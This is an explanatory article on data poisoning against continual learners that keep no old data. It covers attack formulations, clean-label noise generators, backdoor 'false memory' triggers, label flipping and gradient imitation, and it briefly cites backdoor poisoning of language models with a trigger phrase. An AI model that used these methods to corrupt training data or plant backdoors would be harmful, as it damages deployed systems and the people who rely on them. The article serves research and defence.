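# Data poisoning in continual learning without access to past data

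## What does it mean to poison a model that learns in stages?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to damage the resulting model. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with the aim that it performs well on all of them. Many continual learners keep no data from earlier tasks, so someone who supplies the data for a new task can ruin the model's performance on old tasks while leaving every new label correct. Research on such attacks is recent. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier ones, the oldest from 2020.

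### Ten new classes at a time

A model that learns in stages receives its training data in instalments, called tasks. In most of their experiments, Pawlak and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The first task covers 50 classes, and each of the next five adds ten more. During a task, the trainer works with that task's images, and researchers call the system exemplar-free if it stores no examples from earlier tasks.

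Without special precautions, such a classifier does badly. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes those weights to lower the loss, a measure of error on the current examples. If the examples show only the ten newest classes, nothing in them keeps the weights near the values that worked for the first 50. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks would mostly cancel out. But experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks when it sees their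 examples mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

The obvious cure is therefore joint training, which uses the data of all tasks at once and is the usual standard of comparison. Van de Ven and colleagues note that companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all the data at intervals, despite the expense. But the old data may no longer be available. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, explain that it may never have been recorded, may belong to someone else, or may be too cumbersome to reuse in training. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, cite memory and privacy. For instance, a hospital may have to delete patients' scans when a project closes, or a picture library's licence may expire before the next batch of classes arrives.

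### Replay, separate parameters and penalties

Replay comes closest to joint training. The trainer mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for a new one, using either a small store of real examples or artificial ones from a second network trained to imitate the old data. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes a common form of the artificial kind, in which the current task's real data typically get a weight of one divided by the number of tasks so far. On the fifth task, the new data count for a fifth of the loss and the imitations for the rest. Such a system keeps no old examples, but it depends on imitations whose quality is hard to maintain for complex images.

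Another approach gives each task its own parameters. In the extreme case, each task has its own network and nothing is forgotten. However, the system then grows with each task and needs a way to choose the right network for each image.

Regularisation-based learning, the approach that most of the attacks in this field aim at, keeps a single network and adds a penalty for changing it. Training then minimises

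$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i I_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the value of weight $i$ during training, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $I_i$ is an estimate of how much that weight matters to the earlier tasks. Moving a weight of importance 5 by 0.2 adds 0.2λ to the total loss. The same move by a weight of importance 0.05 adds only 0.002λ, so training mostly changes the weights that matter little to the old tasks. The regularisation strength λ scales the penalty on all such changes. Raising it favours stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and lowering it favours plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge.

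How well this works depends on the importance estimates. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which takes each weight's importance from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Each diagonal entry roughly measures how sharply the old task's loss curves upward when that weight moves away from its final value. They compared the penalty to a set of springs, stiffer for the weights that matter more. Each task in their test used handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equally strong penalty on every weight preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the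 second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC led to much less forgetting than plain training, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli's *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), estimates how important each weight is. It adds up how much the weight's movements lowered the loss throughout training, then divides the sum by the square of the distance the weight travelled (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). A weight that lowered the loss a lot while moving only a little therefore gets high importance. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses the same method but sets negative estimates to zero, so that a new task cannot weaken the protection that earlier tasks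 built up.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), Li and Hoiem's method, penalises changes to the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before training on the ten new classes, the trainer runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. Training then fits the network to the new labels while keeping those probabilities roughly the same. The method needs no old images because the new ones stand in for them. Li and Hoiem acknowledged a weakness in this approach: the new images may be a poor sample of the old tasks' images.

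### Three versions of the problem

How hard continual learning is depends on what the model has to work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) separates three cases. Suppose the classifier in the running example has finished its third task and has seen 70 classes. In task-incremental learning, it is told which task each test image belongs to, so it only has to choose among that task's classes, which number ten for task 3. In class-incremental learning, it gets only the image and must choose among all 70. This is harder because it never saw the classes of different tasks side by side, and van de Ven and colleagues report that penalties on weights often struggle here. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when a classifier learns the same ten objects first in indoor light and then outdoors. It isn't told which light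 a test image comes from, and it doesn't have to work that out.

The poisoning literature uses these terms inconsistently. Liu and Ditzler, for example, use "task incremental" for a set-up where the model predicts the class without any task label, which is class-incremental under the definitions above. Before comparing results from different attacks, it helps to check which problem each was tested on.

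### Measuring what the model forgot

The standard gauge of forgetting is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined from a table of accuracies. After each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task so far. With invented figures for three tasks, the table might look like this:

| Model tested after | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
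|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70% | 78% | – |
| Task 3 | 62% | 71% | 79% |

Write $R_{j,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Backward transfer is the average change between the moment the model learned each earlier task and the end of training:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big)=\frac{(62-80)+(71-78)}{2}=-12.5 .$$

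The model has lost 12.5 percentage points on average. This average excludes the last task, which the model has had no time to forget. A positive value would mean that later training improved performance on the earlier tasks.

Backward transfer can reveal forgetting that average accuracy hides. Van de Ven and colleagues describe two models that both average 50% over two tasks. One has 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other has the reverse. If both began with 100% on the first task, their backward transfer is −100 and 0 percentage points, respectively. The second model gets a perfect score only because it learned nothing new, so backward transfer should be reported alongside accuracy on the new task.

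Reported values span almost the whole range. On CIFAR-100, *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports −89.68 for plain training without any protection in the class-incremental case and −62.46 in the task-incremental case. Replaying from a store of 500 examples raised the task-incremental figure to −16.81 but the class-incremental figure only to −74.84. Newer methods do far better. *Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports −3.33 for its own method on the same images, in steps of five classes, and about −7 for two rivals that use adapters, which are small modules added inside a network. The set-ups differ, so the gap only roughly measures progress. Still, an attacker in 2026 may face a learner that forgets very little when it isn't under attack.

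### Poisoning and its neighbours

Feature noise is the most relevant here of several attacks that tamper with inputs or labels. The attacker changes the inputs of training samples, such as the pixel values of an image, but leaves the labels alone. An altered photograph of a bicycle still looks like a bicycle and is still labeled "bicycle". If every altered sample keeps its correct label, this is a clean-label attack. Most versions limit how much each pixel can change with a noise bound, ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.03, no pixel changes by more than about eight of the usual 255 brightness steps.

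In label flipping, the attacker leaves the picture unchanged and changes its label from bicycle to bus. This is simpler, but anyone who inspects the samples can see the error, and attackers often can't control the labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared database but antivirus software or another outside process labels them.

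A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, the attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some training images and label them all "bus". The trained model then performs normally on other images but calls a bicycle with a yellow square a bus. A backdoor requires the attacker to tamper twice, during training and again during use, whereas the feature noise discussed here harms performance on unmodified test images. In a test-time adversarial example, the attacker adds a small disturbance to an image that the trained model is about to classify. This is not poisoning, because the attacker doesn't change the training data or the model.

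Attacks on continual learning involve a poisoned task, whose data the attacker alters, and a target task, whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower. In the running example, the attacker might alter the images of task 5 so that the classifier can no longer recognize the 50 classes of task 1.

### The attacker's problem has two levels

The attacker cannot set the weights directly. The attacker chooses the noise, the victim then trains on the noisy data, and only the trained model shows whether the choice was good. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write poisoning in general as an optimisation problem with another one inside it. For a victim who uses the penalty described earlier, it takes this form:

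$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[L_{\text{new}}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\sum_i I_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The lower line describes the victim's training, which finds the weights θ(δ) that minimize the bracketed expression, using the new images $x$ with the noise δ added and their correct labels $y$. The upper line is the attacker's score, the loss of those weights on the target task. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can subtract the trained model's loss on clean images of the new task, so that noise scores worse if it visibly harms performance on that task.

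Cinà and colleagues observe that in ordinary poisoning the victim's and attacker's objectives conflict, because the victim tries to minimise error on the same data distribution where the attacker tries to maximise it. This conflict eases in continual learning, where the victim minimises error on the new classes while the attacker maximises it on the old ones, so a single set of weights can satisfy both objectives.

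Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for deep networks, because the attacker would have to work out how a tiny change in one pixel affects the final weights through every step of the victim's training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates between the levels. The attacker trains a model on the current poison until it converges, uses that model to improve the poison, and repeats. Even this takes a lot of computation, so attackers shorten it. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) simulate a single training step for each adjustment of the noise.

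### What the attacker has to work with

What an attacker can do depends on four resources. Data from the old tasks let the attacker compute the upper line directly. The current model, before it trains on the new task, is the starting point for simulating the lower line. The new task's data are what the attacker alters, and every attack of this type needs at least some of them. Knowledge of the training method, meaning which penalty the victim uses and how strong it is, makes the simulation faithful. Security researchers call an attack white-box if it assumes full knowledge of the system, black-box if it assumes almost none, and gray-box if it falls in between. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but NIST defends studying them as a test against the worst case.

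The published attacks make very different assumptions:

| Attack | Old tasks' data | Current model | New task's data | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Liu and Ditzler | yes, from the target task | yes | yes | not used |
| Abbasi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pawlak and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |

The bottom row describes an outside supplier who delivers one batch of images and never sees the model. Pawlak and colleagues argue that this is the most realistic case. This attacker has no model to simulate and no old data to score against, so the two-level problem is of no use. The attacker can only apply a stock distortion, such as blur, and hope that it does harm.

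## Why is a model without its old data easy to damage?

A learner that keeps no old data gives three advantages even to an attacker who never sees the model and can only blur some pictures. First, the trainer cannot measure accuracy on old tasks, so damage there can go unnoticed. Second, training on a new task includes no clean old samples to pull the weights back as they drift. Third, a supplier too small to matter in one large dataset can provide all the data for a single task.

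### The trainer cannot measure what the model has lost

In joint training, the trainer can set aside test images from every class and check whether accuracy on any class collapses. A trainer who has discarded the old data has test images only for the newest classes. Han and colleagues point out that accuracy on the new training data may then be the only check before users get the model, and that an attack on an old task need not affect that accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues call an attacker "cautious" if the attacker also protects accuracy on the newest task in case the victim monitors it. Testing is weak even for the new task, because its test images usually come from the same supplier as its training images.

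A hospital that has to delete its patients' scans can't keep even 50 of them to test the model on old tasks. A trainer limited only by memory could keep a small test set from each old task, since it would take up little space, but could also replay those examples during training.

Without old data, the trainer can't measure forgetting, which also makes it hard to choose λ, the strength of the regularisation meant to limit it. Researchers usually try several values on a whole sequence of tasks and report results for the best one. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in real use. They tuned methods on one sequence and evaluated them on another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most state-of-the-art methods failed to reproduce their reported performance. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) considers choosing the settings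 with validation sets from earlier tasks, but acknowledges that needing access to them makes this less realistic. A deployed model may therefore run with a badly chosen λ without its trainer knowing.

Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tried to predict forgetting without the old data. At the end of a task, the method stores the slope of the old loss near the final weights and the 20 directions in which that loss curves most. During roughly the first 5% of training on the next task, it combines this information with the new data to produce a warning score. Kwapong compared the scores with the forgetting that followed across 100 runs per setting, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ordering.

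When forgetting was slow, the new score's correlation was 0.70 to 0.81 on three image collections, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the EWC penalty used as a warning signal in the same way. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved far from the point that the summary described. The new score then did no better than the EWC penalty on any of the three collections, and clearly worse on two. It also failed on a network that had learned the old task only to 78% accuracy. The score ranks runs but doesn't estimate how much accuracy they lose, and Kwapong tested it only on small networks and without an attacker. A trainer without old data may therefore get some warning of ordinary forgetting, but nobody has shown that the warning works under deliberate poisoning.

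### No clean old samples pull the weights back

Experiments on ordinary datasets show how much clean samples can protect a model. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes noise that people can add to their pictures to stop others from training on them. The noise changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on clean images reached 92.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 12.8%, close to guessing, when every training image was altered. But it was still 92.3% with a tenth of the images altered, 89.7% with half altered and 74.8% with nine-tenths altered. Altering a single class mostly harmed that class and left the others largely stable.

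Their explanation looks at a single training step. Suppose a share α of the data carries noise. Write $L_c$ for the loss on the clean images, $L_u$ for the loss on the altered ones, and η for the step size. The gradient ∇ of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. To a first approximation, one step changes the clean loss by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_c\big].$$

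Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular, so their dot product was close to zero. The remaining term always lowers the clean loss, so the noisy images slow the learning from clean images but don't reverse it.

Without old samples, that helpful term disappears. If a step uses only new data, the loss on the old tasks changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, and the attacker can influence $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ through the images. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the step makes the model worse at its old tasks. Only the penalty counteracts this, but it has no effect until the weights have moved, and it approximates the old loss well only near the old weights. Kwapong's summaries failed for the same reason when forgetting was fast.

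Mixing in clean data protects a model against many kinds of noise, but not all. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes noise designed to make the classes themselves harder to tell apart. A network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with this noise cut accuracy to 69.7%, while adding it with noise from existing methods raised accuracy slightly, to 92.5%.

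### A small supplier can fill a whole task

In the running example, a supplier who delivers ten of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes provides a tenth of all the images but every image in one task. Corrupting five of those classes alters 5% of the collection and half of the task. Pawlak and colleagues make this point to defend poisoning such large shares of the data. In ordinary training, there is too much data for a single provider to corrupt so large a share. They add that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, which may not hold within a task.

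Theory suggests that the damage depends strongly on what share of the data is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses how poisoning a small part of one large dataset affects performance on clean data. If the losses are smooth and the clean model sits at its optimum, the weights shift roughly in proportion to the poisoned share, and the clean loss rises with the square of that share. A supplier of poisoned data whose share falls from 10% to 1% would then do about a hundredth of the damage. In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, however, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent. The formula also covers only small shares, so it can't predict what happens when one supplier provides all the data.

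Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that an attacker can drive a model to certain target weights only if the ratio of poisoned data exceeds a threshold that depends on the target. A supplier who provides all the data for a task can exceed this threshold much more easily than one whose images are mixed with millions of others.

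The argument from size applies to attacks on general accuracy but not to backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. So a supplier who contributes very little to a huge joint dataset can still plant a backdoor.

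Learning in stages also gives attackers more opportunities, since each new task brings another batch of outside data. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) stresses this point and also reports successful attacks on learners that store old examples. Some of the paper's attacks require more than a data supplier could do, such as accessing the model or changing labels.

### A constructed example with two weights

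This example uses a very small model to show how correct labels and slight noise can reverse an old prediction. Its numbers are made up and do not come from any experiment. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) gives the general form of the penalised training used here, and uses it to estimate how sensitive a model is to noise.

The model takes two inputs and predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The old task has one sample, the input (1, 0) with label 1, so training on it sets $w_1=1$. The other weight doesn't affect this prediction, so the penalty applies only to $w_1$ and is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1-1)^2$. The clean new task also has one sample, the input (0, 1) with label 1. Training on it sets $w_2=1$ and leaves $w_1$ unchanged, so the model gets both tasks right.

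Now the attacker replaces the new sample with two noisy copies, $(-\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon)$ and $(\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$, both still labelled 1. No input value changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the copies are (−0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.1). A model with both weights at 1 predicts 0.8 for the first copy and 1.2 for the second. If $w_1$ changes to −1, both predictions become exactly 1. Each copy has the same noise in both input values, so a negative $w_1$ cancels the error that the noise causes through $w_2$.

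The victim minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty, which works out as

$$\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2(w_1+w_2)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1-1)^2 .$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero:

$$(w_2-1)+\varepsilon^2(w_1+w_2)=0,\qquad \varepsilon^2(w_1+w_2)+\lambda(w_1-1)=0 .$$

Solving the first equation for $w_2$ and substituting the result into the second gives

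$$w_1=\frac{\lambda-\kappa}{\lambda+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

The old input is (1, 0), so the model's prediction for it is $w_1$. This prediction turns negative when λ is smaller than κ, which is about 0.01 here.

For comparison, suppose that the noise is random. Each input value moves up or down by ε, independently of the other, over many samples. The middle term then becomes $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, and the solution is $w_1=\lambda/(\lambda+\varepsilon^2)$. Random noise can shrink the old prediction towards zero but never make it negative. With ε = 0.1, the predictions are:

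| λ | Old input, crafted noise | Old input, random noise | Clean new input, crafted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.982 |

The correct answer is 1 in every cell. In the top row, the model is almost perfect on the new task, but its prediction for the old task has changed sign. It predicts 0.98 and 1.02 on the two poisoned samples. The typical error on the training data is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 under random noise, so the more harmful data would look cleaner to the trainer.

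The value of λ strongly affects how far the poisoned samples move $w_1$. Keeping both weights at 1 leaves a loss of 0.02 on those samples. Moving $w_1$ to −1 removes that loss but adds a penalty of 2λ. When λ is 0.001, the penalty is only 0.002, so training moves $w_1$ most of the way to −1. When λ is 0.1, the penalty would be 0.2, so $w_1$ stays near its old value.

If the trainer had kept the old sample and counted it equally with the new data, the sample would have added $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$ to the loss. This term is the penalty with λ = 1, which would hold the old prediction at 0.98. A strong enough penalty can therefore fully replace the old data in this model, and it has almost no downside because each task depends on its own weight.

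Old tasks are harder to protect in deep networks than in the example. Many weights matter to both old and new tasks, so protecting the old tasks limits new learning, and the old loss isn't a simple parabola that a penalty can match exactly. The example also makes detection look too easy, since a trainer could notice that $w_1$ has changed sign. Even Kwapong's small networks have well over 100,000 weights, and changes across them are a normal part of learning.

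The noise in this example works because the attacker knows which input the old task relied on. An outside supplier wouldn't know this, so the attack would be harder for them than the example suggests.

### The same corruption in joint and sequential training

Pawlak and colleagues tested whether an attacker can do harm without such knowledge. They corrupted the same classes in joint training and in a sequence of tasks, then compared the damage. For the sequence, they split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. In the version of the attack described here, they blurred all the training images in one of the third task's two classes and left the labels correct. They then tested the finished models on clean images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs, without and with the poison:

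| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned task | Later classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 93.4 → 93.8 | 93.6 → 46.2 | 92.4 → 92.7 | 93.1 → 83.8 |
| LwF | 62.3 → 43.8 | 50.2 → 41.9 | 63.9 → 50.2 | 60.5 → 46.0 |
| EWC | 11.6 → 3.7 | 20.0 → 16.7 | 24.0 → 24.9 | 18.2 → 14.8 |

In joint training, the blur halved accuracy on the poisoned task but barely changed accuracy on the other eight classes. Under LwF, accuracy also fell on classes the attacker had never touched, by 18.5 points on the earlier classes and 13.7 on the later ones. The overall drops in accuracy were closer, at 9.3 points for joint training and 14.5 for LwF. Almost all of the joint model's drop came from the poisoned task, while about nine-tenths of LwF's came from the other four tasks.

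The result for EWC is weaker. Poisoning lowered accuracy on the earlier classes from 11.6% to 3.7%, but accuracy on the later ones rose slightly. Accuracy on the earlier classes had little room to fall, because even with clean data it was barely better than guessing among ten classes. The damage was clearer immediately after the poisoned task, when accuracy on the earlier classes was 6.3%, compared with 22.2% with clean data. On this benchmark, the EWC results therefore support the claim that poison can erase old knowledge, but not the claim that it also hinders later learning.

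The contrast between joint training and LwF also appeared on CIFAR-100, where the researchers blurred five of the ten classes in the fourth task. Accuracy on the later classes was almost unchanged in joint training (66.5% without the poison and 66.6% with it), but fell from 69.7% to 62.3% under LwF.

Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing clean samples, since the joint model trains on clean and corrupted classes together, while the sequential one trains on the corrupted task alone. The comparison can't prove this, because the two kinds of training differ in other ways. LwF was already about 30 points behind joint training before any attack, and the blurred class made up a tenth of the joint dataset but half of its task. A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. When the sequential learner kept a store of 2,000 examples, with all the old ones clean,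 the same attack no longer meaningfully lowered accuracy on the other classes.

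## How can an attacker who holds the old data erase a chosen task?

The earliest attacks on continual learners planted backdoors. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) added a small grey square to 1% of a new task's images and gave those images a wrong label. This created what they called a false memory, which made the model misclassify old-task images carrying the same square. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a mark too faint to see. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, Li and Ditzler (2022) used neither a mark nor wrong labels. They changed only the pixels of some new images, and the model lost accuracy on ordinary images of an old task. Han and colleagues published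 another of these "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels correct, later that year, and Liu and Ditzler published a third, PACOL, in 2023. All three clean-label attacks require images from the task the attacker wants to erase, or similar images, to work out which weight changes would lower the model's accuracy on that task.

### False memories

Umer and colleagues attacked EWC on five tasks made from MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, a shuffled-pixel test of the kind used when EWC was introduced, the attacker added a three-by-three-pixel square to images of the digits 1 to 9 and labelled them "0". After the attacker had poisoned every task but the first, the model classified 98.0% of unmarked task 1 test images correctly, slightly more than a model trained without the attack. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy was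 68.6%. If the model still classified 98% of the unmarked half correctly, it got about 39% of the marked half right.

Poisoning only the last task did much less harm. With half the images marked, accuracy was 91.4%, which implies about 85% on the marked ones, so the square usually failed to cause an error. In split MNIST, where each task is to tell two digits apart, poisoning one task was enough for the attack to work. The model got about 54% of marked images right, close to the 50% expected if it assigned every marked image to the same digit.

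In the 2021 version, the mark was a frame around the digit, made by raising the frame's pixels from 0 to 0.03. The benchmark was rotated MNIST, in which each task turns the ten digits by a different angle. The attacker added the frame to every task 1 test image except the zeros. With 1% of every later task poisoned, EWC's accuracy on these test images was 10%, compared with 88% without an attack. The model classified nearly all the framed digits as zeros, so almost all the images it got right were the unframed zeros.

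Umer and Polikar had to change the method for generative replay, which keeps mixing clean imitations of task 1 into the training data. Against EWC, the attacker could mark images from the current task, since a rotated 7 still looks much like a 7. Against replay, the attacker marked real task 1 images and added them to the later tasks, where they counteracted the clean imitations. Accuracy on task 1, measured in the same way, fell from 96% to 12%. Even a backdoor attack therefore needed old data to defeat replay.

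Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, then poisoned only 1% of the last task's data. On rotated MNIST, this worked as well as poisoning all the later tasks, perhaps because the rotated tasks resemble each other more than shuffled digits do. They also attacked generative replay on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The model assigned 99% of the task-1 images that the attacker marked at test time to the attacker's chosen class. These experiments leave open whether a backdoor survives when the model learns further tasks. Guo, Kumar and Tourani later studied this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* and designed two backdoors to survive such training.

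The model's accuracy on unmarked images of task 1 stays the same, so it doesn't forget the task in the usual sense, despite the titles of these papers. A trainer who had kept some of those images and tested the model on them would find nothing wrong. To do harm, the attacker must also be able to mark the images that the finished model classifies. The clean-label attacks don't require this access.

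### Training a network to produce the noise

Han and colleagues tackle the two-level problem fairly directly, judging the noise by how it affects the victim's training. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, which takes in a clean image and outputs noise within the bound ε. One generator serves the whole task, so the attacker adjusts its weights instead of adjusting every pixel of every image separately.

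Following a change in the noise through the victim's whole training is too expensive, so Han and colleagues split the job. The attacker first trains a copy of the victim's model on images with the current noise and records the weights along the way. This recorded path shows roughly where the victim's weights will be at each stage. The attacker then returns to points on the path and simulates one update from each. In outline, with $g(x)$ for the noise that the generator adds to image $x$, the update is

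$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta;\;x+g(x),\,y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss that the victim minimises, $y$ is the correct label and η is the step size. The new weights θ′ depend on the noise through a single step, so the attacker can calculate which change to the generator would make θ′ worse for the victim. After a round of these changes, the victim would train on different noise, so the recorded path is out of date and the attacker records a new one.

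The attack loss defines "worse" in two parts. One rewards the generator when θ′ makes more errors on the target task. The attacker needs the old data to calculate this part, which involves running old images through the simulated model. The other part penalises the generator when θ′ changes the model's outputs on the remaining tasks. Without this penalty, noise that wrecked the whole network would score very well, but the trainer would notice as soon as accuracy on the new task collapsed. The two parts conflict wherever tasks share weights, because a change that hurts the target task may also alter outputs on the remaining tasks.

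Han and colleagues tested the attack on permuted MNIST with ε at 0.2, which allows each pixel to change by up to 51 of 255 brightness steps. Under EWC, the attack lowered accuracy on task 1 from 90.3% with clean training to 60.1%, while random noise lowered it only to 86.6%. Under Synaptic Intelligence, the attack lowered accuracy on task 1 from 91.0% to 51.9%. EWC's accuracy on the new task stayed near 96%, so a trainer who could test only that task would have seen nothing wrong.

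Training on noisy images might cause some extra forgetting whatever the noise looks like, because they differ from clean ones. The comparison with random noise measures this effect. On permuted MNIST, the effect accounts for less than 4 of the 30 points that EWC lost, and the rest comes from the design of the noise.

The attack did much less damage on split MNIST, but the learner was already doing badly there without an attack, so it had little accuracy left to lose. Umer and Polikar left EWC and Synaptic Intelligence out of their split-MNIST experiments because they saw no point in attacking an algorithm that already fails. The weak result therefore doesn't show that these learners resist poisoning. Because of it, Han and colleagues' evidence comes almost entirely from shuffled digits.

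### Why flipped labels cause forgetting

Li and Ditzler, and later Liu and Ditzler, start from a cruder attack that is known to work and look for clean-label images with the same effect. They do not simulate the victim's training.

In the cruder attack, the attacker takes images from the old task, gives them wrong labels and inserts them into the data for the new one. A 3 from task 1 might turn up in task 4 with the label "8". If one ignores the penalty, a training step on the mixed data changes the weights to

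$$\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{flip}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{flip}}$ is the loss on the old images with their wrong labels. The victim lowers this loss by learning to give wrong answers on the old task. If the learner keeps no old data, the later task holds no correctly labelled 3s from task 1 to outvote the mislabelled ones.

A small number of flipped labels can therefore do a lot of damage. Li and Ditzler tried this on MNIST Fellowship, a sequence of three tasks in which a network learns ten digits, then ten kinds of fashion product, then ten handwritten characters. Digits with flipped labels, equal to 10% of the later data, cut EWC's accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 4.8%. Guessing among ten digits would score 10%, so the model had learned wrong answers as well as forgetting the right ones.

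Liu and Ditzler found that even less poison badly harms generative replay. On rotated MNIST, flipped samples amounting to 1% of tasks 4 and 5 lowered its accuracy on task 1 from 93.3% to 49.6%. The same share lowered EWC's accuracy only from 63.2% to 60.8%. They conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable, although its replayed imitations should reinforce the correct labels. The comparison isn't quite fair, however. Their EWC model reached only 65.9% on task 5, which it had just learned, compared with 94.5% for generative replay, so it probably also learned less from the poisoned samples.

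Label flipping requires the attacker to control the labels, and it leaves visible errors. Here, the old images may also look out of place in the new task. Liu and Ditzler also found flipped samples easier to filter out automatically, as a later section explains.

### Imitating flipped samples with correct labels

The victim's training responds to poisoned samples only through their gradient. If new-task images with correct labels produced the same gradient as the flipped old images, the weights would move in the same way and the model would forget the old task just as quickly. Both papers therefore search for altered images $x^{\text{adv}}$ that satisfy

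$$\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta;\,x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{new}},\,y_{\text{new}}\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta;\,x_{\text{old}},\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

The old images appear only on the right-hand side. The attacker uses them to calculate the gradient to imitate and never puts them in the training data.

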